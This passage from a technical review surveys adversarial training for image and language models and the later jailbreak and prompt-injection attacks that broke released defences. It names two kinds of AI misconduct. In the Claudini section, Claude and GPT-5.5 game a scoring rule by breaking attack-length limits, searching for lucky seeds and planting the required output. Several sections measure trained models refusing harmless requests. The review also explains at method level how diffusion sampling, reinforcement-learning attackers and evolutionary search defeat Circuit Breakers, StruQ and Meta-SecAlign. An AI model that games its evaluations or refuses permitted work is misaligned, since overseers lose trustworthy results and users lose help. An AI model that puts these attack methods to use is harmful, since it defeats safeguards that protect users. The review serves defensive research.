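|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Chen, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 29.1% | 83.9% |
| Djilani and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 | 16.0% | 51.6% |
| Jiang and Chen, ImageNet | 8/255 | 16/255 | 44.4% | 41.2% |
| Jiang and Chen, ImageNet | 4/255 | 16/255 | 62.2% | 41.2% |
| Jiang and Chen, ImageNet | 0.5/255 | 16/255 | 88.4% | 41.2% |

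Robust surrogates did better only when the attack's budget was well above the one used to train them. When the two budgets are equal, the attack often cannot fool even the surrogate, so its changes are probably too weak to fool other models. The best surrogate in this comparison was the least robust of the adversarially trained models, with almost no robustness.

Jiang and Chen also found that input diversity, which most transfer attacks now include, can make attacks less successful. On four ordinary ImageNet targets, it raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust one. They tentatively suggest that averaging over resized images removes noise from an ordinary model's gradients, whereas a robust model's gradients have little noise to remove and the resizing only shifts them. A developer who tests a model using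 a robust surrogate with input diversity may therefore overestimate the model's robustness.

#### Releasing robust weights

Releasing a robust checkpoint thus makes both that model and similar ones easier to attack, even if the similar models' weights are secret. In *RobustBlack*, public robust models closed nearly half the gap between having no access to the Swin-L's weights and having full access.

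However, dozens of robust ImageNet checkpoints are already public, so withholding one more would probably do little to protect other models. Awad and colleagues propose that developers also measure how well attacks computed on their model transfer to others. Djilani and colleagues looked at the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard and found that none of the developers had examined whether their design might help attackers in this way.

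## How released language models are adversarially trained

Developers train language models with the basic loop of adversarial training, in which a program attacks the model and then trains it on the attacked inputs. Much of the rest has to change because language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel's color. There is also no norm that measures how close two prompts are in meaning. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a translation changes nearly every token and keeps the meaning.

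Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench* that attackers of image classifiers usually look for small changes that preserve what the input shows, while attackers of language models may write anything. Language model developers aim to prevent every prompt from producing harmful output, so attacks on these models have no perturbation budget. Researchers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out under a given attack.

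A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model is processing for a user, such as a web page or an email.

Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge that Mazeika and colleagues trained agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. They also found that with older metrics based on matching phrases, the length of the model's answers alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Success rates from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

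### The common loss

The training loss usually has three parts:

loss = −log p(refusal | attacked prompt) + log p(harmful answer | attacked prompt) + utility term

The first part, the "toward" loss, is low when the model is likely to refuse. The second, the "away" loss, is low when the model is unlikely to give the harmful answer. The attack instead looks for the change that makes one particular harmful answer most likely.

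The utility term preserves ordinary behaviour. Without it, the model can satisfy the first two parts by refusing everything. The term is usually the standard training loss on harmless conversations. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the model when its probabilities on harmless prompts differ from the original model's.

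The five methods below differ mainly in what the attack changes during training.

| Method | What the attack changes | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | tokens added after the request | Mistral 7B |
| CAT | token embeddings | Gemma 2B, Phi-3-Mini, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Llama 2 7B |
| LAT | activations inside the network | Llama-3-8B |
| MixAT | the text and the embeddings | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B |
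| DAT | the whole prompt, then its embeddings | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B |

### R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) in *HarmBench*. R2D2 trains a model on real-text attacks generated with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, too many to try. At each step, GCG uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, tests several hundred candidate strings on the model and keeps the best.

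Attacking one request this way takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 requests and their attack suffixes throughout training. In each training step, it draws eight requests from the pool, improves their suffixes with five steps of GCG against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Every 50 training steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

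The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running GCG from scratch on eight requests at every step would have taken over 1,300 GPU-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues claimed that R2D2 resists GCG better than any other defence built into a model. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with ordinary safety training. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack they tested, but by less for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in plain language until the target complies. The researchers concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks.

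### Continuous adversarial training

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) used this for continuous adversarial training (CAT). In each training step, the program takes ten gradient steps to find a change to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer more likely. It limits the ℓ2 length of each token's change to a small fraction of the average embedding length. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type the attacked prompt.

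R2D2's away loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer, while CAT's is log p. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, R2D2's loss improves by only 0.01 and CAT's by 4.6. Without a limit, CAT's loss would keep rewarding reductions in p however small p became, and in early experiments this produced models that refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off below which further reductions hardly count. They also tried R2D2's loss, but could not get a model that was both robust and useful.

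A variant called CAPO needs no harmless conversations. It trains the model to raise the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer to a fixed multiple of the original model's odds, about 7.4 with the usual settings. Going beyond this target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting too far.

Both methods need much less computation than R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds on an A100, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, so the 780 updates in a CAT run would take about 40 minutes. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the network as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. However, they assumed R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps. With the 500 steps given in *HarmBench*, the ratios would be about 75 and 180.

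The developers' main claim was that robustness to changed embeddings carries over to attacks that use real text. They tested this with 40 harmful requests per model, using GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the attacks' success rates before and after training.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
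| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The claim clearly holds for GCG and AutoDAN, but for PAIR it depends on the model. The paper describes the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini as 100% robust to all the attacks, but its appendix includes an attack that succeeded on 17.5% of requests. That attack puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the harmful request.

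The gains come from attacking the embeddings during training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the same loss but left the embeddings unchanged, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 points. Training with a single large attack step protected against GCG about as well as training with ten steps. However, they tested the single-step version only against GCG, which relies on gradients, so the model may have masked its gradients, as some image models trained with one-step attacks do.

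In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer an explanation for why robustness carries over from embeddings to text. They study a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause in this model by changing the examples themselves. The limit is lower when training uses larger changes to the embeddings. This result is only suggestive for real language models, which are not linear and produce text instead of a single number.

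### Perturbing activations and mixing attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes its changes deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied it to harmful behaviour in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). LAT runs the model up to a chosen layer, changes the activations there by at most a fixed distance, and runs the remaining layers on the changed values. Activations at an inner layer already combine information from several tokens, so changing them may act more like shifting the meaning of the prompt than changing one word.

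He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that, for language models used as classifiers, the attack's eight PGD steps still take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They cut total computation by 29.6% on average, partly by computing the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model, but the trained models were somewhat less robust.

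In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues combine jailbreaks written in real tokens with continuous attacks, which change the embeddings. They argue that earlier methods generalised poorly because they used either continuous attacks alone or a narrow set of slow text attacks. They claim that their models resist a wide range of attacks significantly better than earlier ones, and that the method scales to large models.

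### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues think all these methods fail to address a different problem. A model may resist an optimised suffix but answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. Such prompts are ordinary text that the training set happened not to include, and better attacks on the prompts in the set will not necessarily find these missing ones.

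Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), first creates more varied prompts with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they can continue a prompt but cannot easily work backwards from an answer. A diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text. Hu and colleagues give it the opening of a harmful answer and let it write prompts that could have led there:

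1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts.
2. They try each prompt on the model they want to train and score how harmful its answer is.
3. They keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 1,600 in total.
4. They train on these prompts with a version of CAT, which perturbs the embeddings at every step.

The resulting models were tested with 100 harmful requests and five attacks. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random scramblings of a request's spelling and capitals, and direct sampling asks the plain question 1,000 times. Inpainting uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeded.

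| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

The next best method, MixAT, had 77% and 75% in the last column. The comparison favours DAT because inpainting is the strongest attack in the set and uses the same kind of generator that wrote DAT's training prompts. The other attacks' low success rates against DAT are better evidence of general robustness, though other methods did about as well against those attacks.

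The embedding changes and the generated prompts both matter to the method. Without the embedding changes, the Best-of-N attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B 88% of the time. In another experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the diffusion model generates prompts with nearly the same distribution as real ones, the average loss on the generated prompts is close to the average loss on real prompts. They did not measure how close the two distributions are. The theorem assumes that training uses the generated prompts unfiltered, whereas DAT keeps only the most effective 1.6%.

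### Related methods with prepared examples

Several well-known robust models were trained without recomputing attacks against the model as it learned. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues train on a prepared set of harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, their method pushes the model's activations away from those of the original model, so that it cannot continue a harmful answer even after starting one. On harmless text and refusals, it keeps the activations close to the original. When they left out the refusals, robustness rose but the model's general abilities got worse. They released a version of Llama-3-8B and claimed it was highly robust even to attackers who can change the embeddings without limit. Schwinn (2024) soon disputed that claim in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

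StruQ and its successors address prompt injection. StruQ separates the user's instruction from the data with reserved markers, then fine-tunes the model on examples that teach it to ignore instructions injected into the data. *SecAlign* (2024) also shows the model an answer that obeys the injected instruction and trains it to prefer the one that doesn't. *SecAlign* claims strong security even against optimised attacks unlike those in training, but says that the method does not protect against jailbreaks. It mentions optimising new injections at every training step as a possible extension, which would turn the method into adversarial training.

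*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) builds its training examples automatically. Suppose one example is a request to summarize a review, and another is a request for a translation. A program inserts the translation request at a random position in the review. The original model then writes a summary of the untouched review, which becomes the preferred answer, and the translation, which becomes the rejected one. Using the model's own answers and varying the position should keep training from changing unrelated behavior, such as writing style. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original.

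### Needless refusals

Adversarially trained language models often refuse harmless requests. XSTest measures this with safe questions that sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues report the share of them that each model answers:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.660 | 0.748 |
| CAT | 0.464 | 0.544 |
| LAT | 0.444 | |
| MixAT | 0.456 | 0.388 |
| DAT | 0.464 | 0.464 |
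| Circuit Breakers | 0.672 | |

Llama-3-8B answers about two-thirds of the questions before CAT training and fewer than half after it. Circuit Breakers seems to avoid this drop, but its training data included XSTest, so its score is weak evidence of how it would handle new questions.

This loss barely shows up on common tests of ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-3-8B's score barely changed with CAT, from 0.638 to 0.637. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. When they added the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217. The original Zephyr, Gemma, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral models refused none.

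R2D2 had partly learned to recognise a style of request. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless instructions written in the same grammatical form as its harmful training requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request was phrased with "Could you please". It also answered a question about building a bomb when it was phrased this way. The CAT version of Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of the same harmless instructions, and the CAPO version answered 90%.

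Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. Fu and Wang had another language model compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. Mistral 7B won 91% of the comparisons before CAT and 16% after. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell less, from 91% to 77%.

Counting refusals does not show whether an answer makes sense. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that Circuit Breakers turned 77.1% of Llama-3's answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous into gibberish. Yet the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell by only 0.18 points. The difference may come from the prompts, since requests that sound dangerous are more likely to trigger the defence.

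### When a checkpoint differs from the recipe

A paper's description of a training method does not always show how the released model was trained. *HarmBench* describes R2D2 as training for 500 steps with eight attacked requests per step, but Xhonneux and colleagues consulted the published code and counted 2,000 steps with 32 attacked requests per step. Their own paper gives two perturbation sizes for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.1 in the text and 0.3 in the list of settings.

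Later researchers often train their own models with a published method instead of downloading the original checkpoint. The CAT scores on XSTest come from versions that Hu and colleagues trained on base models the original paper did not use. They removed the cut-offs, replaced the utility term and set no practical limit on the size of the embedding changes. The fall from 0.660 to 0.464 is therefore evidence about this type of training, but the original CAT checkpoints may refuse more or less often.

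## What later attacks did to the released language models

Developers of robust language models tested them mostly with existing attacks, and the models usually did well. In 2025 and 2026, researchers attacked several of these models with new methods or much more computation. The attacks all look for a jailbreak or a prompt injection, but they search in different ways.

| Search method | How it works | What it uses from the target |
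|---|---|---|
| Gradient search over tokens | swaps tokens that the gradient marks as promising | weights |
| Reinforcement learning | trains a second language model to write attacks that score better | outputs, sometimes with probabilities |
| Evolutionary search | has a language model vary the best attempts so far | outputs |
| Diffusion sampling | generates many prompts that would fit a harmful answer | nothing until it tries the prompts |
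| Human testers | people revise their own attempts | outputs |

### Prompts sampled from a diffusion model

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues tested distributional adversarial training (DAT) and four earlier methods against the same five attacks, using Llama-3-8B as the base model. A judge model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful on a request if any answer scored above 0.5.

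Lüdke and colleagues (2025) introduced the diffusion attack in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. The table's last column gives their own results on three public checkpoints, with 2,000 prompts per request instead of 1,024. The table leaves out the fifth attack, which repeats the plain request and succeeded at most 13% of the time.

| Training | Gradient search | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion, 1,024 prompts | Any of the five | Diffusion, 2,000 prompts |
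|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | |

For CAT, LAT and MixAT, the other four attacks succeeded only on requests where diffusion sampling also succeeded. Without diffusion sampling, the attacks succeeded on at most 17% of requests to the CAT model. Results were similar on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where diffusion sampling succeeded on 92% of requests to the CAT version.

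Gradient search exploits quirks of one model, so its prompts often fail on others. Diffusion sampling generates prompts without using the target model. The diffusion model learned which prompts go with which answers from much the same internet text as other language models, so a prompt it writes to fit a harmful answer tends to work on many of them. The sampled prompts also read like ordinary text, so a filter that blocks improbable strings would probably let them through. With only 100 prompts per request, the attack succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5, whose weights are secret, while prompts from gradient search on a Llama model succeeded on 4%.

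A success rate of 98% does not mean that nearly every prompt works. If each prompt has a probability α of succeeding, the probability that at least one of N independent prompts succeeds is

1 − (1 − α)^N

If each prompt has a 0.1% chance of success (α = 0.1%), an attacker gets the model to comply with a request about 10% of the time with 100 prompts and about 86% of the time with 2,000. Lüdke and colleagues found that adversarially trained models took more samples to break than ordinary ones. The training therefore made successful prompts rarer, but an attacker who can make thousands of attempts can still get through.

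DAT is much more robust than the other methods in this comparison, but the evidence is narrow. One research group at the Technical University of Munich built both DAT and the diffusion attack it resists so well, and DAT's published results appear to come only from that group. Lüdke and colleagues mention follow-up work that made the attack more successful by tuning the diffusion model to produce more harmful prompts, so DAT's 32% may rise.

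### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that most developers of language model defences test them against fixed lists of old attacks or weak optimisation methods. They attacked 12 defences with methods chosen for each. Most developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences.

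Three of the 12 defences train the model itself: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues attacked the first two with reinforcement learning. An attacking language model writes a prompt, receives the target's answer and a score, and tries again, up to five times per session. After many sessions, training updates the attacker's weights to favour whatever scored well. This attack succeeded on 100% of harmful requests to Circuit Breakers and in every StruQ case they tried.

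An evolutionary search attack on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with access to tools such as email and chat. AgentDojo's own fixed injections had succeeded only 2% of the time.

The result for Circuit Breakers contradicts its developers' claim that the model is highly robust. Gradient search succeeded on only 3% of requests in Hu and colleagues' test, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem. Meta-SecAlign's 2% is still correct for the fixed injections, but it is almost no help in predicting how the model would fare against an attacker who can revise them.

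Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to defeat defences by hand. The competitors beat every challenge. On a selected subset, evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of scenarios and the humans in 100%, so the search missed attacks that people could find. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any competitor broke it, so it does not show that a typical tester is better than the search.

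### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Gradient search did poorly in most of these tests, and Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for language models. *Claudini* (2026) shows that better algorithms can make it much stronger. In that study, AI agents started with the code and results for 33 existing attacks and had a fixed computing budget. In each of about 100 rounds, an agent wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the results to try to improve the next one.

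In the main experiment, the agents practised by trying to make three ordinary models output random sequences of tokens. This task is unrelated to harmful requests or any particular defence, so an algorithm that does well at it should be good at searching in general.

The researchers then tested the agents' best prompt-injection algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, which none of the agents had practised on. In each of 50 test cases, the attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. Against the 70-billion-parameter version, algorithms by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time, and the best one by GPT-5.5 succeeded 92% of the time. Against the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%.

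The strongest earlier attack reached 82% on the larger model after the researchers tuned its settings with a standard optimisation program, so most of Meta-SecAlign's weakness was visible without any AI-written algorithm. Two very different search methods defeated the same defence, but the 100% here and the 96% on AgentDojo are not directly comparable, because outputting one word is a simpler goal than AgentDojo's tool-using tasks.

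The agents mostly combined parts of published attacks and tuned them. Their few new ideas were ways to continue when the search got stuck. Claude did much worse when it started with only one existing attack instead of the full library, even with internet access. *Claudini* nevertheless proposes agent-designed attacks as the minimum test for any new defence.

In a separate experiment, Claude also began to cheat after it ran out of real improvements, using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its training score rose sharply, but its results on new test cases did not improve. GPT-5.5 cheated by putting the required output directly into the attack's starting text, which satisfied the scoring rule without improving the search. The researchers excluded that version, which also did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned earlier attack.

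### Whether recomputing attacks makes the difference

Nasr and colleagues compare their results with the history of image models. In their view, training against weak attacks or attacks prepared in advance fails, and adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are "optimized inside the training loop". Even then, they expect models to resist only the kinds of attack used in training.

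Their experiments cannot settle this for language models because they grouped Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign as models trained on existing attacks and did not test CAT or LAT, which recompute their attacks throughout training. Hu and colleagues tested CAT and LAT alongside Circuit Breakers. Best-of-N succeeded on 56% of requests to Circuit Breakers and on none to CAT or LAT. All three models failed about equally against diffusion sampling.

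These models differ in other ways too. A cleaner comparison comes from the version of DAT that Hu and colleagues trained without embedding attacks:

| Training | Gradient search | Best-of-N | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed embedding attacks (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Prepared diffusion prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% |

Training on the recomputed attacks protected the model against gradient search and Best-of-N but did little against diffusion sampling. Training on the prepared prompts did almost the reverse. Optimising attacks inside the training loop is therefore not enough, and prepared examples can help considerably if they resemble the later attack. More effective prompts also gave better protection. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective diffusion prompts for each behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the share of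 requests on which the model withstood diffusion sampling fell from 78% to 39%.

The results fit part of Nasr and colleagues' view, that robustness extends mainly to the kinds of attack used in training. But none of the five attacks tested trains an attacker against the finished model, so even DAT might do much worse against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

### A defence tested against trained attackers

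Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) did run such a test on their own defence, activation consistency training (ACT), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. ACT uses pairs of prompts, such as a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it. It trains the model so that, just before it begins to reason, its activations for the disguised request match the original model's activations for the plain one. The pairs stay fixed throughout training, so ACT is not strictly adversarial training.

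Shah and colleagues applied ACT to five reasoning models and used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each. They did the same for an alternative called BCT, which trains on the same prompts but teaches the model to reproduce the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain prompt. The attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended models. ACT reduced the success rate of jailbreaks to nearly zero on three of the five models.

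ACT protected less consistently against prompt injection. Neither method held up on Gemma-4-E4B, and on Phi-4-reasoning BCT was more robust, at a cost in ordinary accuracy. The results for GPT-OSS-20B show how misleading fixed tests can be:

| GPT-OSS-20B, injection success rate | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark | 29.6% | 4.4% |
| Trained attacker, AlpacaFarm benchmark | 37.0% | 57.4% |

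The two rows use different benchmarks, but a developer who saw only the first row would have picked the model that did worse against the trained attacker.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that already concluded in favor of complying. The BCT models often went on to give the harmful answer, while the ACT models still refused. In the ACT models, the refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning starts.

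ACT is some evidence that training can give real robustness without recomputed attacks. But the attackers were small models, with 1.5 billion parameters for injections and 7 billion for jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues did not test gradient attacks, which anyone who downloads the weights could run, and they acknowledge that such attacks might succeed.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Attacks on language models have no perturbation budget, so a test has to limit the attacker's effort instead. Papers set very different limits on the number of attempts and the computation per attempt.

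Attack success also depends on other settings, such as the length of the added text or the choice of attacking model. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore argues that evaluations should report how success varies across settings. Against LAT, for example, gradient search succeeded on 9% of requests in Hu and colleagues' test and 20% in Lüdke and colleagues' test, even though the teams overlapped and used the same 100 requests and the same threshold for harmful answers.

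Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Fu and Wang try each attack prompt five times and report the average success rate, while Hu and colleagues count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the expected average is 20%, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 67%. Both measures are valid, but the second is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

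An attack success rate can understate a model's weakness, but it can also overstate it if the judge model makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, then by the calculation above, 2,000 attempts at each request would make a perfectly safe model look broken on 86% of requests.

Such false alarms probably do not explain the diffusion results. Lüdke and colleagues also ran Best-of-N with 2,000 attempts per request and the same judge. It succeeded on only 2% of requests to MixAT and 6% to LAT, so the judge must very rarely flag ordinary refusals. Diffusion prompts may produce more borderline answers, which are harder to judge, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with a second judge.

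The problem gets worse when the attack uses a judge's score to improve itself. In an early version of one attack on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues let the attacker choose the words that the target had to output. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions, and got a high score without testing the defence. For this reason, the researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven language models and finds that even their ranking depends on how one measures success.

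Human testers avoid some of these problems and still find attacks that programs miss. But a competition is expensive, and its result depends on who takes part and how long they try. Researchers can't repeat it exactly for each new model, as they can with AutoAttack for image classifiers.

### Fine-tuning the released weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it on harmful examples, after which they need no adversarial prompt. Some developers train models in advance to resist this, with limited success. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six such defences on four models. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. The main exception was Zephyr-7B defended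 with VAA, which stayed nearly harmless throughout but was much less capable from the start. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports better results from adversarial training against simulated fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, its model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. With another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%.

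## Why more training has not ended the attacks

More images, larger networks and more varied attacks have all improved adversarial training. Yet the best CIFAR-10 models still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack, and new prompts still get past language models trained this way. Researchers have blamed too little data and computation, a conflict between robustness and accuracy, a badly chosen training target, and attacks that were missing from training, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

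### Too little data or computation

A model needs more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Each input in the task is a long list of numbers, made by adding heavy random noise to a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s for one class and to the opposite pattern for the other. The learner has to estimate the pattern from labelled examples.

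Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest learner takes a single example and uses its numbers as the weights of a linear classifier. Nearly all of these weights are badly wrong, but on an ordinary new input the errors cancel out, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker can use the sign of each weight to choose which way to push each number, so that the errors add up. Changing each number by about 0.25 is enough to fool the classifier on a typical input. The required change rises to about 0.86 if the learner averages 25 examples, and to 1.0 if the weights are the true pattern.

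Schmidt and colleagues studied a simplified setting in which each input is a noisy copy of one of two patterns, and longer inputs carry more noise. They proved that one example is always enough for ordinary accuracy, but that the number any learning method needs for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image, that square root is about 55. Real photographs are not noisy copies of two patterns, so this figure is only a hint of how large the difference might be.

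Real networks do show signs of a data shortage. More training on the same images can make a model less robust, an effect called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the network kept improving on its attacked training images. Stopping at the peak gained about as much as the newer training methods of the time, and no other standard remedy for overfitting did much better on its own.

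Developers have since added hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far that could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted curves to the results. One of these, for perfect synthetic images, has the form

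L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the test loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found by fitting. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. With lower-quality images, E is higher.

The curves indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the record holder, which had 267 million. With good synthetic images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be roughly three times as large. Bartoldson and colleagues used these guidelines and more computation to train the model that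 leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list.

The long-range forecast is much less encouraging, because robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect training images. The researchers estimate that people also score about 90%, and matching them would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of 2024. The researchers' best model took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends to nearly a billion times the computation of any training run it is based on.

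The estimated ceiling also depends on the type of curve fitted to the data. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three types, two of which include a minimum loss like E. For the same set of synthetic images, the minimum is 0.56 in one and 0.55 in the other. The third type has no built-in minimum and predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is lower than the other two allow at any scale. The measurements show that returns are diminishing, but the exact ceiling is partly an assumption. It also applies only to this recipe, and the transformer by Wu and colleagues has since scored about a point higher than the best of these WideResNets.

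Data alone seems to help even less when models have no adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 ordinary pretrained models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on patterns, corruptions and changes of style. Their fitted line is

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

This gives a fall from about 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, four times the drop for a tenfold increase in data, though the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The DINOv2 models beat others trained on far more images, probably because their developers selected the images more carefully. None of the attacks used gradients or had a size limit, so the study does not test how adversarial training scales against norm-bounded attacks.

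### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

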